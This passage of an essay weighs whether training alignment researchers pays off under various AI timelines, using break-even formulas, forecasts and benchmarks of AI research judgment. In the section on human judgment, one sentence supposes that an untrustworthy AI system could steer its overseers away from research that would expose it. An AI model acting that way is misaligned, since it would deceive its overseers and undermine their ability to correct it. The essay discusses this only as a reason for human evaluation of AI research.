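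| Stated purpose | Mainly training, to both Maya and the funder | Important research to Tom, training to the funder |
| Stopping point | Week 5, if the detector gives no usable signal and her practice designs haven't improved | When the paper is finished |

Suppose the lie detector behaves inconsistently and Maya has nothing to publish, but the outside researcher clearly prefers her later plan, while Tom's paper gets into the workshop. A programme that counts papers will record Tom's project as the success, although only Maya's mentor has evidence that a fellow learnt something. One comparison of two plans is noisy, so the programme should put more trust in a pattern across many fellows than in Maya's result.

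A small version of Tom's project would suit a beginner who has never run an evaluation. The beginner could finish it in two weeks, without writing a paper, and it might well pass all five checks. Tom could supervise and spend the other ten weeks on the harder question.

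## How timelines change the case for training

Even a fellow who learns a great deal from a project needs time to apply what she learned. If AI systems take over alignment research a month after Maya finishes her fellowship, learning to plan experiments better will have improved only one month of her work.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. One reason he gives for waiting is that people see distant threats poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safer might find that another danger was greater, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

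Other work is more valuable when done early. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because more years remain in which to use it. Recruitment can compound, since some recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Changing a movement's direction also does more good when done soon. Some research has to happen in sequence, so it can't all wait for the final years, though Ord was least certain of this reason for starting early.

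He concluded that people should put more early effort into growth, training and choosing a direction, and leave more research on specific risks for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth could produce ten times as much value. He made an exception for early research that attracts people to the field or shows which risks are real.

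These conclusions depended on having plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which respondents gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. He expected the best career advice to shift from building the movement to specialist technical work over the coming decades. If only a few years are left, his reasoning supports doing much more of the specialist work now.

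Ord later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct research early even when the danger is probably far off. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, and each additional piece of research will matter more.

### How long training takes to pay for itself

A simple formula shows how much time training needs. The useful horizon, H, is how long a human researcher's alignment work can still affect the outcome. Suppose someone could start now and produce one unit of research a year. Instead, they train for d years, producing a fraction a of that output while training and 1 + g units a year afterwards.

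research without training = H

research with training = ad + (1 + g)(H − d)

The second is larger if

H > d(1 + g − a) ÷ g

| | Fellowship | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Length in years (d) | 0.25 | 5 |
| Output during training (a) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Later gain (g) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Horizon needed | half a year | 7 years |

The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for alignment researchers. With these numbers, the fellow gives up a month and a half of work and makes it up in the three months after the fellowship. The doctoral student gives up two years of work and needs two years at double the output to make it up.

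A later gain of one-half is generous for 12 weeks, because Feldon and colleagues found little benefit from short courses. If the gain is only one-tenth, the fellowship needs a horizon of a year and a half. A doctorate needs a horizon of ten years instead of seven if it contributes nothing to safety while it lasts.

The formula also assumes that the trainee could have started useful research immediately. If they would otherwise have worked outside alignment, the training doesn't displace any alignment research, so even a few months of good work afterwards is a gain, before subtracting the mentor's time and the money spent.

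### When the horizon is uncertain

Nobody knows how long the useful horizon is. Suppose that it has the same chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted, and that its average length is m years. The chance that it outlasts the training is then e^(−d/m), and the expected amounts of research are

without training = m

with training = m × [a(1 − e^(−d/m)) + (1 + g)e^(−d/m)]

Training pays if

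m > d ÷ ln(1 + g ÷ (1 − a))

For the doctorate, g ÷ (1 − a) is 2.5, and the natural logarithm of 1 + 2.5 is about 1.25. Dividing five years by 1.25 gives a break-even average horizon of about four years, much less than the seven years needed when the horizon is certain. The fellowship breaks even at an average horizon of a little over four months.

The doctorate does better under uncertainty because long futures count for more. The student can lose at most two units of research, but the possible gain has no limit. With an average horizon of four years, there is a 71 per cent chance that the horizon ends before the student finishes, and an 11 per cent chance that it ends too soon afterwards for the training to be worthwhile. In the remaining 17 per cent or so of cases, the doctorate gains four units on average, which is enough to make up for the losses in the other cases.

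This calculation gives a year of research the same value whenever it happens. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the doctorate needs an average horizon of about 36 years, while the fellowship still needs less than five months. The case for long training may therefore depend as much on how quickly research loses value as on when advanced AI arrives.

### How soon trainees become useful

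Both formulas assume that the trainee starts useful work as soon as the training ends. If the trainee first spends w years looking for a post and produces nothing, the formula for a known horizon becomes

H > [d(1 + g − a) + w(1 + g)] ÷ g

A six-month job search raises the horizon a fellow needs from half a year to two years. For a short programme, helping fellows find work quickly can matter more than shortening the programme.

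Kairos thinks its best participants now become useful much faster than they used to. When it started in 2024, it estimated they would take one to three years to have an impact, and it considered redirecting much of its effort in case advanced AI arrived first. In 2026 it lowered the estimate to about five to nine months, and it is now expanding its support for university groups.

Kairos mentions several lines of evidence but mainly describes one, that many promising people have recently moved into the field unusually fast. It attributes this to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some to drop out of university and others to leave well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, a group it says is hard to define precisely.

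A typical SPAR mentee probably takes longer to have an impact. Kairos published neither a count nor a definition of impact. If it identifies promising people partly by how quickly they act, its estimate will be too low even for them. People who leave university early also save time by skipping training, so their speed is weak evidence that training has become faster. It is better evidence that able people can contribute with less training than Kairos used to expect.

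### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives fairly distant dates. The institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed.

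Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
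|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median), 2039 (25 per cent chance), if it happens by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median), if it happens by 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65 per cent chance before 2028 |

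Differences between the milestones explain part of the gap. AI could take over research at an AI company well before it outperforms professionals in every other office job. But the last forecast in the table uses a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's, so most of the disagreement is real.

Recent experience supports the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

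The institute's survey contains a similar example. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People can underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right about how hard it is to automate every profession, but the example is a reason to treat the 2050 date with caution.

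Another weakness of the short forecasts is that they change quickly. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

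In its August update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. One member gave a 60 per cent chance that AI could replace a leading company's human programmers by January 2030, and an 80 per cent chance by 2035. He went below the model's figures of 70 and nearly 90 per cent because he thought the model was too confident.

The period in which new researchers can contribute may end later or earlier than these dates. A company might prefer AI researchers to human ones but still get better results by using both. If governments or companies slow AI development, as Lifland and colleagues urge them to, people will also have longer to contribute. But companies might commit to a way of training and overseeing advanced systems before those systems exist, and later research would then have little influence.

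With the illustrative inputs, a fellow who starts in January 2027 breaks even in July. A student who starts a doctorate in September 2027 finishes in 2032 and breaks even in 2034. If AI takes over alignment research at the end of 2027, the fellowship could still be worthwhile, but the doctorate will have been a mistake.

Someone who can't decide between the forecasts can combine them. Suppose the horizon has a 70 per cent chance of lasting two years and a 30 per cent chance of lasting 20. The doctorate reduces the student's research output by 0.8 units in the short case and increases it by 13 in the long one, an average gain of about 3.3, so it is worth starting even though the student will probably never get to use it. But Cotton-Barratt's argument implies that a unit of research is worth more in the short case, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. If it is worth more than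 seven times as much, starting research immediately is better.

### How AI changes what training is worth

AI that does research can change the value of training to a person long before it ends the useful horizon. Suppose an untrained researcher runs 50 experiments a year and 20 per cent of them are useful. Training in coding raises the number of experiments to 75, while training in judgment raises the useful share to 30 per cent. Later, AI agents can run 500 experiments a year for anyone, and later still they can also choose the experiments, 40 per cent of which are useful.

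| Useful experiments a year | No training | Trained in coding | Trained in judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose and run experiments | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| People choose, AI runs | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| AI chooses and runs | 200 | 200 | 200 |

When AI takes over only the running of experiments, the gain from training in coding falls from 50% to zero. Better judgment still gives a 50% gain, but that now means 50 more useful experiments a year instead of 5. Once AI also chooses experiments better than people do, neither kind of training adds anything.

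People who train just before agents can run experiments also give up very little, because the work they put off soon becomes much easier. In 2014, Ord similarly gave better future tools as one reason to delay research.

### Two tests of AI judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments when someone else has set the problem. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects like selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The tested model described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which ran it and reported the result. After each result, the model designed the next experiment, and this continued until it had used 40 hours on a single chip or five days had passed.

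The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had the same limits and the same coding agent, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically reached a given score with less than half the computing time. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

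Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a good answer, has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test by a trainee in Anthropic's fellowship and two Anthropic researchers, produced a very different result. The team showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in about 60 per cent of 92 pairs, and the other models did about as well as guessing. Each model's score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The team estimated that human researchers would score 77 per cent.

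Differences between the models tested don't fully explain the contrast, because Claude Opus 5 took both tests. It did about as well as guessing on the safety proposals, but on four of the TasteVal tasks it was 1.12 times as efficient as the experts, or roughly level with them.

Both results can be right because the tests measure different kinds of judgment. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and every experiment produces a score, so a model can recover from a poor choice within hours. Someone comparing two safety proposals has to predict which would teach the field more before anyone has run an experiment and without an agreed measure of success.

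Jaffe and Sherburn removed some of this feedback by withholding the scoring method on four tasks, and Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

The tests also use different standards of correctness. TasteVal uses the results of experiments, while the Anthropic test uses the opinions of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Those researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77 per cent figure applies after discussion, to pairs where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality.

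Baig and colleagues examined the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21 per cent, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. So a model that disagrees with these researchers could be right, and a fellow who learns to agree with experienced researchers may not have learned to choose better projects.

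In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers on language processing, and each model proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But Kanke found no evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was better than the first one it had written down.

This suggests that models can produce plenty of worthwhile experiments but are not yet good at picking the best ones. Kanke did not test whether people would pick better. The value ratings also came from AI models, so they may be unreliable if models are poor judges of research.

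### Whether human judgment will gain or lose value

Many people in the field expect automation to make human judgment more valuable. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior technical work and more demand for research taste. Companies still seem to leave the largest decisions to people. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

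People also remain better at some of the work between choosing a problem and running the experiments. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. A fellow who learns to make these checks can catch errors that an AI agent might otherwise pass on to everyone who uses the result.

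In alignment especially, people who can evaluate research proposals would still be useful even if an AI system chose safety research better than they did. The system's overseers might not know whether to trust it, since an untrustworthy system could steer them away from research that would expose it. Evaluating its proposals gets harder, though, as its judgment further exceeds people's.

The opposing view is that this advantage won't last. In June 2023 GPT-4 was 3 per cent as efficient as the experts on TasteVal, and about three years later Opus 5.5 had passed them. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap on safety proposals as well. Fable 5 already scored 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. It did worse when both proposals answered the same question, partly because it gave too much weight to how well each one fitted the question.

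When Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to one of the AI Futures Project's models, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing problems, which they did not measure, improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. The AI Futures Project had adjusted some of its assumptions in August after seeing early TasteVal results, so the two groups' forecasts are not fully independent.

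Nobody has found AI producing fundamentally new ideas in these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by AI models, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. It found none among the human experts' submissions either, so the result doesn't show that people are more original than AI.

The evidence favours the first view for choosing research problems and the second for designing experiments with a clear score. Both could prove right in sequence, with human judgment gaining value while AI runs the experiments and losing it once AI also chooses them well. The period when judgment is gaining value would have to last only a year or two to justify a fellowship as training, but a doctorate would require a much longer period, or at least a fair chance of one.

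For mentors, this weakens the case for projects that mainly teach a fellow to optimise a score, since most fellows have less experience than the experts whom Opus 5.5 outperformed. It strengthens the case for projects in which the fellow chooses the question and checks what the agents report. AI could also speed up this kind of training. If agents cut the work of a 12-week project to three weeks, a fellow could choose four questions instead of one and find out which had a usable answer. The fellow would still need much longer to find out which answers mattered.
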